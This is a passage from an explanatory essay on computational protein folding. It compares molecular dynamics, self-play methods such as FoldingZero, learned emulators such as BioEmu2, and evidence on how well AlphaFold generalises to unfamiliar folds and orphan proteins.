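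The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds and contained just over 400 folding or unfolding events, or about 20 microseconds (ten billion steps) per event. The Anton supercomputer could simulate about 10 to 20 microseconds a day for systems of this size, so each event took the whole machine a day or two. By comparison, a self-play game of chess took about 3.7 seconds on one of the 5,000 chips that DeepMind used.

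These were also among the fastest-folding proteins known. A protein that takes 10 milliseconds to fold would need about 500 times as much simulated time per event, or more than a year on Anton for a single attempt. Specialised hardware has improved since then, but *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) still describes the computation needed for adequate sampling as the main limit on molecular dynamics.

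Jumper knew this approach first-hand. He worked at D. E. Shaw Research and co-authored *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of folding and other protein motions on Anton. In the 2025 talk he says that he lost access to the custom hardware when he left for graduate school. He wanted to keep working on the same problems without simply doing less of the same thing, so he turned to statistics and machine learning.

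Errors in the force fields would remain even with unlimited computing power. The 2011 team had to replace one protein, the Engrailed homeodomain, because its native state was unstable in simulation. The three proteins that deviated most from experiment were all three-helix bundles, which the researchers took as a hint of a small flaw in their force field, though the high simulation temperature may also be responsible.

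Other comparisons found larger disagreements. The same group simulated part of a protein called villin with four different force fields. According to *On the Validation of Protein Force Fields Based on Structural Criteria*, the results corresponded to temperatures up to 60 degrees apart, and none matched the temperature of the experiment. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (Lindorff-Larsen, Maragakis and colleagues, 2012) compared eight force fields with laboratory measurements, partly to find out whether some favour helices and others favour sheets, the two common local patterns in proteins. *The Role of Force Fields and Water Models in Protein Folding* compared two standard combinations of force field and water model on fast-folding proteins. The stability of the folded state and the speed of folding differed substantially between them, mainly because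 of the water model.

A self-play system trained on a protein-folding simulator would learn to fold proteins under that simulator's physics, but its results alone would not show whether that physics was right. Similarly, two chess programs with different rules for how a knight moves could each produce an excellent player of its own version, and nobody could tell from the games alone which version was chess.

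### Folding on a grid

Real proteins have no exact score, but researchers can study an artificial protein that does. The hydrophobic-polar (HP) model reduces the twenty amino acids to two types, H for those that avoid water and P for those that mix with it. The chain lies on a square grid, with one residue on each grid point, and may not cross itself. Two H residues form a contact when they sit next to each other on the grid without being neighbours in the chain. Each contact lowers the energy by one, so the best fold is the one with the most contacts. For example, the chain HPPH has no contacts when it is straight, but folding it into a U brings its two ends together and gives one contact. Finding the best fold becomes extremely hard as chains grow longer because the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

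*FoldingZero* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2018) applied AlphaGo Zero's method to the hydrophobic-polar lattice model of protein folding. The program places one residue at a time, going forward, left or right, and runs 300 search simulations for each choice. When the chain is complete, it counts the contacts between hydrophobic residues and uses that count as a training label in place of a game's result.

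The search formula needed one change. A chess result always lies between −1 and +1, but a long chain can have dozens of contacts, which would swamp the bonus for exploring. The program therefore divides the average count by an upper limit:

$$R_{\text{upper}} = 2 \times \min(\text{H residues at odd positions},\ \text{H residues at even positions})$$

If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the chain alternates between black and white squares, so a contact always joins an odd-numbered residue to an even-numbered one. Each residue has four neighbouring squares, and the chain takes up two of them unless the residue is at an end, leaving room for at most two contacts.

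FoldingZero also replaces the opponent with a periodic comparison between its latest network and the best earlier one. Both fold the same 500 test sequences, and the latest network replaces the earlier one if it makes more contacts. Li and colleagues call this competition, but neither network affects the problems the other has to solve. The comparison resembles the test AlphaGo Zero used to decide which network should generate games. The supply of problems stays fixed at about 9,000 sequences from the PDB, reduced to H and P.

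After about two days of training, the team tested the program on standard sequences with known best results:

| Chain length | Contacts found by FoldingZero | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 8 |
| 36 | 13 | 14 |
| 48 | 18 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 21 |
| 60 | 32 | 36 |
| 85 | 49 | 53 |

FoldingZero found the best fold only for the shortest chain, and 89% of the possible contacts overall. An older method based on genetic algorithms reached the best possible score on all seven chains for which it had a result. But FoldingZero beat a plain tree search even when that search ran more simulations, so its network had learned something useful. Li and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of earlier methods and suggest that the approach could extend to more realistic models.

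The difficulty lies in extending this from the grid model to real proteins. The grid model's score is certain because its inventors defined it, just as the inventors of chess defined checkmate. A perfect player of this game would still not know the shape of ORF8, because real proteins have twenty kinds of residue, do not lie on a grid, and depend on more than contacts between H residues for their stability.

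Later work stayed mostly with the simplified game. *Lattice Protein Folding with Variational Annealing* (2025) cites a study that tried several reinforcement learning methods on chains of up to 36 residues, including a version of AlphaGo Zero with some pretraining. The 2025 paper uses a different type of network and gradually lowers a simulated temperature to find good folds.

*DeepFoldit* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to more realistic proteins. It trained a network to raise the scores of unfolded proteins in Foldit, an online puzzle game from the University of Washington in which people bend protein chains to earn points for plausible shapes. In some documented cases, Foldit players produced better structures than the algorithms of the time. Foldit has an on-screen score, as Atari games do, but the score only estimates how plausible a shape is. A high score gives researchers a reason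 to look more closely at a shape and check it against experimental data, whereas a win in chess needs no further checking.

### Learning from simulations

A network can learn to imitate a simulator's output instead of using the simulator during training. BioEmu, a network from Microsoft researchers, predicts the range of shapes a protein takes rather than a single structure. *Seek and You Shall Fold*, a 2025 paper that builds on BioEmu, describes BioEmu's three stages of training. The network learned first from structures in the AlphaFold database, then from more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the 2011 folding study. Finally, its developers adjusted it to match laboratory measurements of many proteins' stability.

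BioEmu2, the successor to BioEmu, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. Gastegger and colleagues trained it on simulations and on experimental and predicted structures. A user can ask it for a single structure like those in the PDB, a range of shapes at room temperature, or the shape a molecule would reach after a given time. It generates samples orders of magnitude faster than molecular dynamics.

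BioEmu2's spread of shapes differed from that of long simulations by an average free energy error of between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol corresponds to a factor of about five, so a shape that a protein takes 10% of the time in the simulation might appear in only 2% of BioEmu2's samples. For single proteins and pairs of proteins, BioEmu2 also found only about half of the states that an equally large sample from the simulation would contain. For proteins with small molecules attached, it found at least as many states as the simulation sample would.

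Hassabis's criteria allow for a learned simulator, so a fast emulator like BioEmu2 might supply the missing one. But BioEmu2 learned its spread of shapes from simulations that used Amber, a common family of force fields, and the test scores it by agreement with simulations of the same kind. A low error therefore shows that it reproduces the simulations well, including any mistakes in the force fields. The structures it trained on also come from the PDB, either directly or through the predictions of models that learned from it, so a network that trained against BioEmu2 would be learning from solved structures at second or third hand.

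Laboratory measurements still help. The first BioEmu remains better than BioEmu2 on single proteins, probably because BioEmu2 has not yet had the final adjustment to measured stabilities. Even with that adjustment, BioEmu's results are learned approximations and not direct physical simulations, according to the review *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026). It warns that an incorrect starting structure can lead to an incorrect range of shapes, and gives the protein pro-IL-18 as an example.

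### Physics as a reward

Recent work has also used calculated energies as training feedback, which is closer to reinforcement learning. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025) starts from a diffusion model that can already predict protein structures and first trains it further on simulated motions from ATLAS, a collection of molecular dynamics runs. The researchers then calculate the physical energy of different shapes of the same protein and train the model to generate the lower-energy ones more often.

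They tried two ways of doing this. One uses only which shape in a pair has the lower energy. The other, their own method, also uses the size of the energy difference. Suppose one pair differs by 0.5 kcal/mol and another by 5. The first method treats the two pairs alike, but if these are differences in free energy, the better shape should be about twice as common as the other in the first pair and more than 4,000 times as common in the second. Energies also vary widely with the size of the protein, which made training unstable.

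During both stages the researchers adjusted only the diffusion module, which produces the coordinates, so the parts of the network that interpret the sequence kept what they had learned earlier. The physical feedback changes how often the model produces each shape, but the procedure does not require the model to discover a fold that the original could not predict.

*ProteinZero*, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning for protein design, the reverse of structure prediction. The model receives a target shape and proposes a sequence that should fold into it. A program can then score each attempt by predicting the structure of the proposed sequence and measuring how closely it matches the target. This check is not available in structure prediction, where the target structure is unknown.

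Even for design, the obvious rewards were too slow to compute. AlphaFold's database searches and the calculations of FoldX, a program that estimates stability from physical formulas, take minutes to hours per protein. The team replaced them with ESMFold, which needs no alignment, and a quick approximation of stability, making scoring 26 to 87 times faster and cutting training from months to days. The team chose to reward similarity to the target shape, measured by TM-score, rather than ESMFold's confidence in its own prediction. But ESMFold learned from solved structures, so a sequence that exploits one of its errors would still earn a high reward. A kind of self-play is possible here only because supervised learning has already produced a model that can score the designs.

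### Measurements and human moves

AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games, but those games recorded amateurs' choices, including their mistakes. The PDB contains measurements of real proteins, so a network that reproduced its structures perfectly would be correct to within the accuracy of the experiments. AlphaGo Zero's result therefore doesn't imply that AlphaFold would do better without the PDB.

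A laboratory is better compared to the solver whose correct moves improved AlphaZero's play at Chomp. The laboratory's answer doesn't depend on anyone's skill at guessing structures, just as the solver's doesn't depend on anyone's skill at Chomp. But the laboratory is slower, since the solver can label any Chomp position on request.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper similarly calls AlphaFold "a predictor of this experiment" and says the team can therefore state very well how reliably it reproduces the experiment's result. He does not present it as a model of the whole cell.

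Human judgement affects the archive because researchers choose which proteins to study and interpret blurred or incomplete data to place the atoms. Jumper told Williams about one misinterpretation. In March 2020, DeepMind published predictions for several proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. A computational biologist objected that one prediction had two copies of the protein where a 2006 paper indicated four, and that part of the structure was in the wrong place. The team spent a month trying to get AlphaFold to produce the expected structure and failed. The earlier measurements turned out to be correct, but researchers had misinterpreted them, and nearly all of DeepMind's conclusions about the structure were right.

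This is a single case, and Jumper was describing his own team's success, but it illustrates why training on measurements differs from training on opinions. A system trained to imitate biologists' conclusions might well have repeated the misinterpretation. AlphaFold was trained on thousands of other structures, so its training did not push it toward that paper's interpretation.

The PDB limits AlphaFold mainly because many proteins are missing from it. Jumper said in 2025 that researchers were discovering new sequences about 3,000 times faster than new structures, so most proteins AlphaFold might be used on have no measured structure to learn from or to check the prediction against.

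## How accurate AlphaFold is on unfamiliar sequences and folds

A common objection to supervised learning is that a model cannot go beyond the fixed set of examples it was trained on. If that is strictly true, AlphaFold should succeed on proteins related to solved ones and fail on any shape that no laboratory has deposited in the Protein Data Bank.

### Four degrees of novelty

A protein can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a fixed archive offers different help with each.

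| Kind of protein | What the archive holds | What a model that only copied would do |
|---|---|---|
| New sequence in a solved family | The structure of a homologue with a similar sequence | Succeed |
| New family with a known fold | The right shape, but in proteins with no visible relationship to this one | Succeed only if it could tell which shape to copy |
| New fold | Helices, sheets and turns, but never in this arrangement | Fail |
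| Orphan, with few or no known homologues | Perhaps the right shape, but no alignment that points to it | Usually fail |

Mouse haemoglobin is a new sequence in a solved family if the archive contains human haemoglobin, because their sequences match at most positions. Many enzyme families with no detectable relationship share a fold called the TIM barrel, a ring of eight strands surrounded by eight helices, so a newly discovered family may well have it too.

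Orphans differ from the other three because the difficulty is a lack of related sequences, which can arise even if the fold is very common. A protein with a new fold, however, may have thousands of sequenced relatives, so a test that removes similar structures can leave its alignment intact. This matters when interpreting nearly all the experiments on AlphaFold.

### Proteins solved after training

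At the 2020 CASP round, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å across 87 protein domains, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.85–1.16 Å and 2.7–4.0 Å, so the choice of proteins is unlikely to explain the gap. When all atoms were counted, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

For a larger test, DeepMind took structures that the PDB released after the training cut-off. It removed structures solved by nuclear magnetic resonance, chains with fewer than 80 located residues and chains longer than 1,400. It then kept one chain from each cluster of similar sequences, which left 10,795. Finally, it dropped every chain that had a match in the older archive with more than 40% identical residues, even if the match covered little more than 1% of the chain. The median backbone error for the remaining 3,144 chains was 1.46 Å. This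 is higher than the CASP figure partly because it covers whole chains, so it includes errors in how domains are positioned relative to each other.

This result shows that AlphaFold 2 works on more than near-copies of its training examples. It is weaker evidence of accuracy on new folds, because a chain whose closest solved relative shares 35% of its residues passes the filter, and proteins that similar usually have the same fold. Many of the 3,144 chains are therefore distant members of solved families, or members of new families with known folds.

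There is less evidence on new folds, but it also suggests that AlphaFold 2 is accurate. Jumper and colleagues report that its accuracy stayed high in a separate DeepMind test on new folds. It also scored highly on the free-modelling targets in 2020, though some of those proteins may have had familiar shapes. One target was an RNA polymerase from a virus that infects gut bacteria, a single chain of 2,180 residues with no structural homologue. DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on it after the competition, without human intervention, and the network positioned its domains correctly relative to one another.

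### The number of known relatives

Alignment depth affects accuracy more sharply. Jumper and colleagues plotted AlphaFold 2's accuracy on recent PDB chains against alignment depth, leaving out chains that get much of their shape from contact with different proteins. Accuracy fell substantially below about 30 sequences, and adding sequences beyond about 100 brought only small gains.

Depth counts a group of near-duplicates as roughly one sequence, so an alignment with many rows can still be shallow. Suppose a search finds 500 homologues of a viral protein, but 490 come from strains of one virus and match one another at more than 80% of positions. If the other ten differ from those and from one another, the depth is about 11, well below the threshold.

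The plotted depth is also the median over the chain's residues, so it can hide a shallow region. A protein of 300 residues with a depth of 500 over its first 200 and 5 over the rest has a median depth of 500, yet AlphaFold has almost no evolutionary evidence for the last third.

Jumper and colleagues suggest that the threshold exists because the network depends on the alignment early on to find roughly the right shape, but depends on it much less when refining that shape into an accurate model. This would explain why removing the environmental sequences greatly reduced accuracy for only a few CASP targets. Cutting a protein's alignment from 5,000 related sequences to 500 leaves it above the threshold, while cutting it from 60 to 10 takes it below.

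Templates matter mainly in the same region. They add little to AlphaFold 2's accuracy unless the alignment is shallow or missing.

### Training on a fraction of the archive

All these tests use networks trained on the whole archive, so they can't show how much of it AlphaFold needs. OpenFold made it possible to test this because its training code is public. Training it fully takes about 50,000 hours of graphics processor time, but Ahdritz and colleagues found that it reaches around 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. This made it practical for them to train it from scratch many times on reduced data.

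The full training set has about 132,000 different protein chains. The team drew random subsets of 1,000 to 17,000 chains and trained a network on each for at least 7,000 steps. They tested the networks on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, a service that continuously checks prediction programs against newly released structures. They measured accuracy with lDDT, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

A network trained on all the data reached a peak score of 83 after 20,000 steps. When trained on 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, it had passed 81 after 7,000 steps, and with only 1,000 chains it still reached 64. AlphaFold 1, which trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 62 at the 2018 CASP round. The comparison is rough because the proteins were different, but it is consistent with Jumper's remark that the design of AlphaFold 2 was worth a hundredfold increase in data.

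The other 122,000 structures may still be useful. The fully trained OpenFold scores about 90 on CAMEO proteins, and the short runs miss features that barely affect lDDT, such as the rarer kinds of helix. Learning speed also varied considerably between three runs that used 10,000 chains each.

### Removing whole folds and classes

A random sample of 10,000 chains still contains most of the common folds. To test on unfamiliar shapes, Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole categories from the training data, using a classification of protein domains called CATH. CATH sorts domains into four classes by how much of each domain is helix or sheet. A helix is a coiled stretch of chain, and a sheet is a set of extended strands lying side by side. The classes are divided into 42 architectures, which describe the general layout of the helices and strands. The architectures are divided into 1,385 topologies,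 which also reflect how the chain connects the helices and strands, and which correspond roughly to folds. The topologies are divided into superfamilies of related proteins.

In one set of runs, the team held back 100 randomly chosen topologies and trained networks on all, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the others. In another, it held back five architectures and trained on the same fractions of the rest. In the last, it trained one network only on domains made mostly of helices and another only on domains made mostly of sheets. None of the networks could use templates, which might have shown them the missing shapes.

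The following scores are all on the same CAMEO proteins, so they can be compared with each other:

| Training data | Mean lDDT |
|---|---|
| All topologies except the 100 held back | 80.6 |
| Half of them | 78.6 |
| A tenth | 67.8 |
| A twentieth | 56.7 |
| All architectures except the five held back | 79.5 |
| Half of them | 76.3 |
| A tenth | 62.7 |
| A twentieth | 58.6 |
| Mostly helices | 68.9 |
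| Mostly sheets | 71.3 |

Discarding half of the known topologies lowered accuracy by two points. For the smallest training sets, variety mattered more than quantity. A network trained on a tenth of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains drawn at random.

CAMEO proteins include many familiar shapes, so the direct test of whether the networks can predict unfamiliar folds is their accuracy on categories they never trained on. The network trained on a twentieth of the topologies, about 2,000 chains, scored nearly 60 on the held-back topologies. A network trained on only one of 42 architectures also scored nearly 60 on others. The networks trained almost entirely on helices or almost entirely on sheets scored above 70 on domains that contain both.

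A predicted structure that scores 60 is far from accurate, and a biologist would not trust its details. But a network that could only reproduce stored folds should have failed completely on these proteins, and none of the predictions did.

Ahdritz and colleagues looked closely at two proteins. Lsi1, a channel through which rice takes up silicon, consists almost entirely of helices, and TMED1, a human protein that helps move other proteins around the cell, consists of sheets. The network trained on helices predicted Lsi1 accurately, but in TMED1 it failed to form proper sheets and added a small helix that doesn't exist. The network trained on sheets predicted TMED1 reasonably well, but in Lsi1 it misaligned helices and added a sheet that doesn't exist. In both cases the errors followed the training data, as one would expect, but the overall shape was still recognisable. Some stretches that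 should have been sheets followed roughly the right path, but their atoms were placed too imprecisely for the standard software to recognise them as sheets.

Both networks' training data included some examples of the other pattern, because domains that CATH classes as mostly helical often contain a strand or two, and mostly strand domains often contain a helix or two. The experiment therefore shows that a network can get the rough shape right after training on a few examples of a pattern, but it doesn't show that a network could do so without any.

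### Known parts in new arrangements

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and how these relate to the alignment, and that it depends less on whether the overall fold appeared in its training data.

The order in which OpenFold learns supports this. After 1,000 training steps, its predictions had a GDT above 50 for ten-residue fragments but below 10 for whole proteins. By step 3,000, the scores had risen to about 90 for fragments and 70 for whole proteins, and in the finished network they were only ten points apart. OpenFold learned the exact geometry of helices and sheets late, after it had nearly finished learning the general path of the chain.

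A model that has learned how neighbouring strands fit together can build sheets it has never seen. For example, four strands can lie side by side in 12 different orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. Each of the three neighbouring pairs can run in the same direction or in opposite directions, which gives 12 × 8 = 96 arrangements. If the archive contained only 30 of them, such a model could still build the other 66, which a model that only stored whole sheets could not, provided something indicated which strands touch. AlphaFold gets that information from the alignment.

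The strong claim fails for new folds because it assumes that each training example is a whole protein. Most of what the network learns comes from much smaller pieces. The 132,000 chains contain millions of these pieces, and an unfamiliar fold is usually made up of familiar ones.

Unlimited training examples do not guarantee this kind of transfer. The Go programs trained on many ring attacks still lost to rings of a slightly different size. How far a network generalizes depends on whether its design lets it reuse what it has learned, and AlphaFold's triangle updates and residue frames suit proteins well.

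The OpenFold experiments are limited in what they can prove because they use lDDT, which can be high even when the global arrangement is inaccurate, and because they leave the alignments unchanged. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 learns the relationship between an alignment and a structure, not between a single sequence and a structure, and that older methods extracted contacts from alignments without training on any structures. A held-back fold was new to the network, but its alignment still held a good deal of information about its shape. Whether the network has also learned some of the physics that makes one arrangement more stable than another is a separate question.

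### Orphans, designed proteins and environmental sequences

Orphan proteins lack the related sequences that were still available in the OpenFold experiments. Many come from viruses, whose proteins change so fast that their relatives soon become unrecognisable, or from organisms with few sequenced relatives. AlphaFold then receives an alignment with one row, or a few nearly identical ones, which cannot show which positions vary together.

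Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can predict a small fraction of natural proteins to high quality without an alignment of related sequences. They take this as a sign that the networks have learned some general rules of folding. For most natural proteins, however, a single sequence gives AlphaFold too little information.

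One alternative is a protein language model, which needs no alignment at prediction time. In *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* (2022), Chowdhury and colleagues reported that such a system was on average more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on orphan proteins and some classes of designed protein. AlphaFold 2 is weakest on these proteins, so it is fairly easy to outperform there.

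Designed proteins have no natural relatives either, because people invented their sequences. Yet AlphaFold often predicts a designed protein's structure well from its sequence alone. The designer starts with a target shape, usually made of straight helices, regular sheets and short loops, and picks amino acids that strongly favour it. An evolved protein also has to bind a partner, move or break down when the cell no longer needs it. Its sequence reflects all of these demands and need not make the shape obvious.

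Success on designed proteins is weak evidence about natural orphan proteins, partly because the sample is biased. Designers now commonly run AlphaFold on their candidates and make only those it predicts will fold into the intended shape, so the designs that reach a laboratory are often ones that are easy for AlphaFold to predict.

Environmental sequences deepen the alignments of proteins that already have relatives, but they also include many proteins unlike anything in the archive. Environmental sequences make up most of the atlas that Biohub built with ESMFold2. Callaway and Naddaf report that Biohub claims better results than AlphaFold 3, but the advantage they describe is in predicting complexes, especially antibodies bound to their targets.

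Steinegger's question about unusual proteins remains open, and there is reason to expect language models to do poorly on them. A language model can do without an alignment largely because it was trained on many members of a protein's family and retains some information about how they vary. If a protein has no known relatives, the model had no such examples to learn from. Training on billions of sequences leaves fewer such proteins, which may explain ESMFold2's improvement over its predecessor, but those that remain are no easier to predict than before.

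In CASP16, the 2024 round, no team relied on a language model alone to predict single proteins, and teams that used one alongside AlphaFold did no better on average than teams that didn't. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that improving AlphaFold's inputs already helps as much as adding a language model, and they say how best to use language models is still an open question. ESMFold2 came out too late for that round.

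### How many folds remain unseen

AlphaFold's accuracy on new folds would hardly matter in practice if nearly all natural proteins had folds that already appear in the PDB. The 1,385 topologies in the OpenFold experiment come from about 440,000 domains, so the PDB contains the common ones many times over. But we cannot tell from the PDB how many folds occur only in proteins that nobody has studied.

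Databases of predicted structures allow a rough count of unfamiliar structures. *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) grouped the 214 million structures then in the AlphaFold database by shape. Leaving out shapes that occurred only once, there were 2.3 million groups. About 31% had no annotation and might represent undescribed structures, but these groups were small and contained only about 4% of the proteins. *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains* (Lau and colleagues, 2024) divided the same database into nearly 365 million domains. After duplicates were removed, 77% resembled a superfamily already in CATH, and thousands appeared to have new folds.

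If those thousands of unseen folds exist, they outnumber the known topologies. They are also rare, so a protein picked at random is unlikely to have one. The count depends on how different a fold must be to be considered new rather than a variation on an old one, since protein shapes blend into each other.

Both surveys rely on structures predicted by AlphaFold. If AlphaFold cannot predict a fold, the database holds only a low-confidence structure for that protein, which a careful survey discards. If AlphaFold confidently predicts a fold that doesn't exist, the survey may count it as a discovery. The first error lowers the apparent number of unseen folds and the second raises it, and nobody knows which has the greater effect. The database also left out viral proteins, which are among the most likely to have unusual sequences. Christine Orengo, a computational biologist at University College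 London and one of the researchers on the 2024 survey, told Callaway and Naddaf that the ESMFold2 atlas could reveal more new folds, but that its predictions need evaluating first.

### CASP16 and CASP17

Blind tests avoid this circularity, because a laboratory solves each structure. In the main phase of CASP16, teams predicted 42 protein chains, which the assessors divided into 74 units, mostly single domains. Yuan and colleagues found that at least one team got the fold of each unit right, and they call single-domain fold prediction nearly solved. They found no significant link between prediction quality and whether the PDB held a detectable template. CASP had stopped scoring template-based and free modelling separately in 2022, because the distinction no longer predicted much.

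This is the clearest evidence against the strong claim, but "no fold wrong" refers to the best model that any team submitted, and a biologist studying one protein usually has only one program. On some units, 95% of the teams scored below 60 on GDT even on their best attempt.

Accuracy still rose with alignment depth. Bacterial proteins had the deepest alignments, while proteins from viruses and from organisms such as animals and plants tended to have shallower ones. Viral proteins were also harder to predict because many exist only as part of a larger assembly. Teams that built deeper alignments than AlphaFold's standard search provides did somewhat better, as did those that used AlphaFold 3 instead of AlphaFold 2.

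The hardest case was a fragment of a bird virus's protein. The virus makes one long chain and cuts it into separate proteins, but the fragment studied in the laboratory ends partway through one of these, so its sequence does not occur in nature. Most models showed the end of the fragment as the long helix that it probably forms in the complete protein. In the experiment, it folds back and joins a sheet. Only a few teams predicted this correctly, including one that generated an unusually large number of candidates. The alignment contains information about how the natural protein evolved, but not about how the chain folds when it is cut in a new place. AlphaFold is similarly insensitive to many mutations.

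Another protein, an enzyme that inserts pieces of DNA into a genome, has slightly bent helices, but most teams predicted longer, straight ones. Related proteins don't share the bends, so the alignment was misleading here too. Yuan and colleagues also blame the training data, which favours regular structure. In support of this, they found more unusual backbone angles in the experimental structures than in the best models. Tan and colleagues had found the same smoothing in AlphaFold's database.

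Some of the disagreement between predicted and experimental structures may come from the experiments. Predictions matched less well where the experimental structure was of poor quality. For a protein from a turkey virus, most teams predicted a helix where the experimental structure had a flexible loop, and Yuan and colleagues think the protein may take both forms.

Progress between 2022 and 2024 was slight. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improving predictions of single-protein backbones. John Moult, who said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, told Randolph in August 2026 that many related problems remain, including how proteins switch between shapes.

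According to CASP (2026), the 2024 results suggested that performance had reached a plateau. For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers therefore chose targets to expose the remaining weaknesses. They asked laboratories for membrane proteins, chains of more than 1,000 residues, and proteins with weak evolutionary information, such as those from viruses and parasites or with shallow alignments.

毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for China's Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on single proteins in an international contest, in both the combined score and the accuracy of the overall structure. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then selects among their candidates, the step at which most teams were weak in 2024. The ranking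 shows that this approach beat its competitors, but it does not measure how closely the models matched experimental structures for proteins with few known relatives.

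## Whether AlphaFold learned physics or recalls structures

Researchers have proposed two explanations for how AlphaFold predicts a structure from a sequence. The learned-energy hypothesis is that training on solved structures gave the network an internal score that is best for a protein's real shape, much as free energy is lowest for the native structure. The recall hypothesis is that the network links a sequence, or a pattern in its alignment, to structures or pieces of structures from its training set. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, a review by researchers who favour recall, describes this as sophisticated pattern recognition.

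The two explanations differ most in what they predict for a sequence unlike any training example. A network with an energy function should be able to distinguish a good structure for that sequence from a bad one, even if it could not find the good one unaided. A network that only recalls would have no suitable structure to return, or would return a relative's structure even when the evidence favored a different one. OpenFold's partial success on withheld folds rules out the simplest form of recall, in which the network stores only whole folds, but the network could still be recalling smaller pieces or close relatives.

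### Ranking candidate structures without an alignment

Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence determines its structure, yet AlphaFold 2 also needs an alignment. To explain this, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) suggest in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that the network can score shapes accurately but cannot search all the possible shapes for the best one. The alignment's correlated columns show roughly where to look. The later layers then improve the rough shape in small steps, like a program minimizing energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov call this part of the network an "unrolled optimizer".

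To test the idea, they removed the alignment and supplied a starting point by another route. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be right or wrong, in the place meant for a template. They replaced the decoy's amino acids with blanks and removed almost all of its side chains, so that only the shape of its backbone remained. AlphaFold then produced its own structure and its usual confidence scores, and the researchers rated the decoy by

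$$C = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy},\ \text{output})$$

The last factor is needed because the confidence scores describe AlphaFold's output, which can differ from the decoy. Suppose the pLDDT, written as a fraction, is 0.90 and the pTM is 0.85. If the output is close to the decoy, with a TM-score of 0.95 between them, the decoy's combined score is 0.73. If the output has a different shape, with a TM-score of 0.5, the combined score is 0.38.

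The main test used 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of decoys for each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared AlphaFold with Rosetta, a modelling program with a hand-designed energy formula, and with DeepAccNet, a neural network that estimates how accurate structural models are. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the decoys in exactly the right order.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
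|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without an alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of 0.408, below the usual threshold for a correct fold. The network could therefore identify good structures that it could not predict from the sequence alone.

Laboratories had already solved the structures of the 133 proteins, so AlphaFold may have trained on many of them. Targets from the 2020 CASP round are a cleaner test, because their structures were unpublished when DeepMind collected its training data. The organisers took the 150 best models that automatic servers submitted for each target and had other programs pick the most accurate. Ranking the models by AlphaFold's score did this significantly better than every method entered in the competition.

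Roney and Ovchinnikov's design experiment is evidence that AlphaFold relates a protein's shape to its sequence, rather than ranking decoys only by how protein-like they look. They fixed a backbone and adjusted the sequence until AlphaFold's predicted distances matched that backbone. The resulting sequences agreed with the natural ones at 29.1% of positions, about as often as sequences designed with energy formulas like Rosetta's. Choosing randomly among the twenty amino acids would give about 5%.

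Another objection comes from the researchers' own preliminary tests, in which AlphaFold became overconfident in decoys whose sequences were close to the target's. A physical energy depends only on the atoms, so the label attached to a wrong shape should not improve its score. But in training, a template with a nearly identical sequence is usually right, and the network seems to have learned to rely on that too. The researchers used blanks in the main test to prevent this.

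Roney and Ovchinnikov also use "energy" loosely, to mean a function that is best near the native structure and generally follows the probability of each shape. They do not claim that its values are free energies. A score could rank decoys almost perfectly by their distance from the native structure and still be wrong about how stable the protein is.

If the network's score is good and its search is poor, a better search should improve its predictions. One experiment linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and one to score them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second's confidence. Without alignments, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with running AlphaFold normally on the single sequence. Some searches got stuck on wrong structures, but their low confidence scores often showed that they were wrong.

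### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two folds. RfaH, which regulates genes in *E. coli*, has a tail domain that forms a bundle of helices while the protein is inactive. When RfaH binds a particular DNA sequence and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, the domain refolds into a sheet. Lee and Porter estimate in their review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. A network that has learned an accurate energy function should give both folds of such a protein good scores, while one that recalls structures should favour whichever fold it links most strongly to the sequence.

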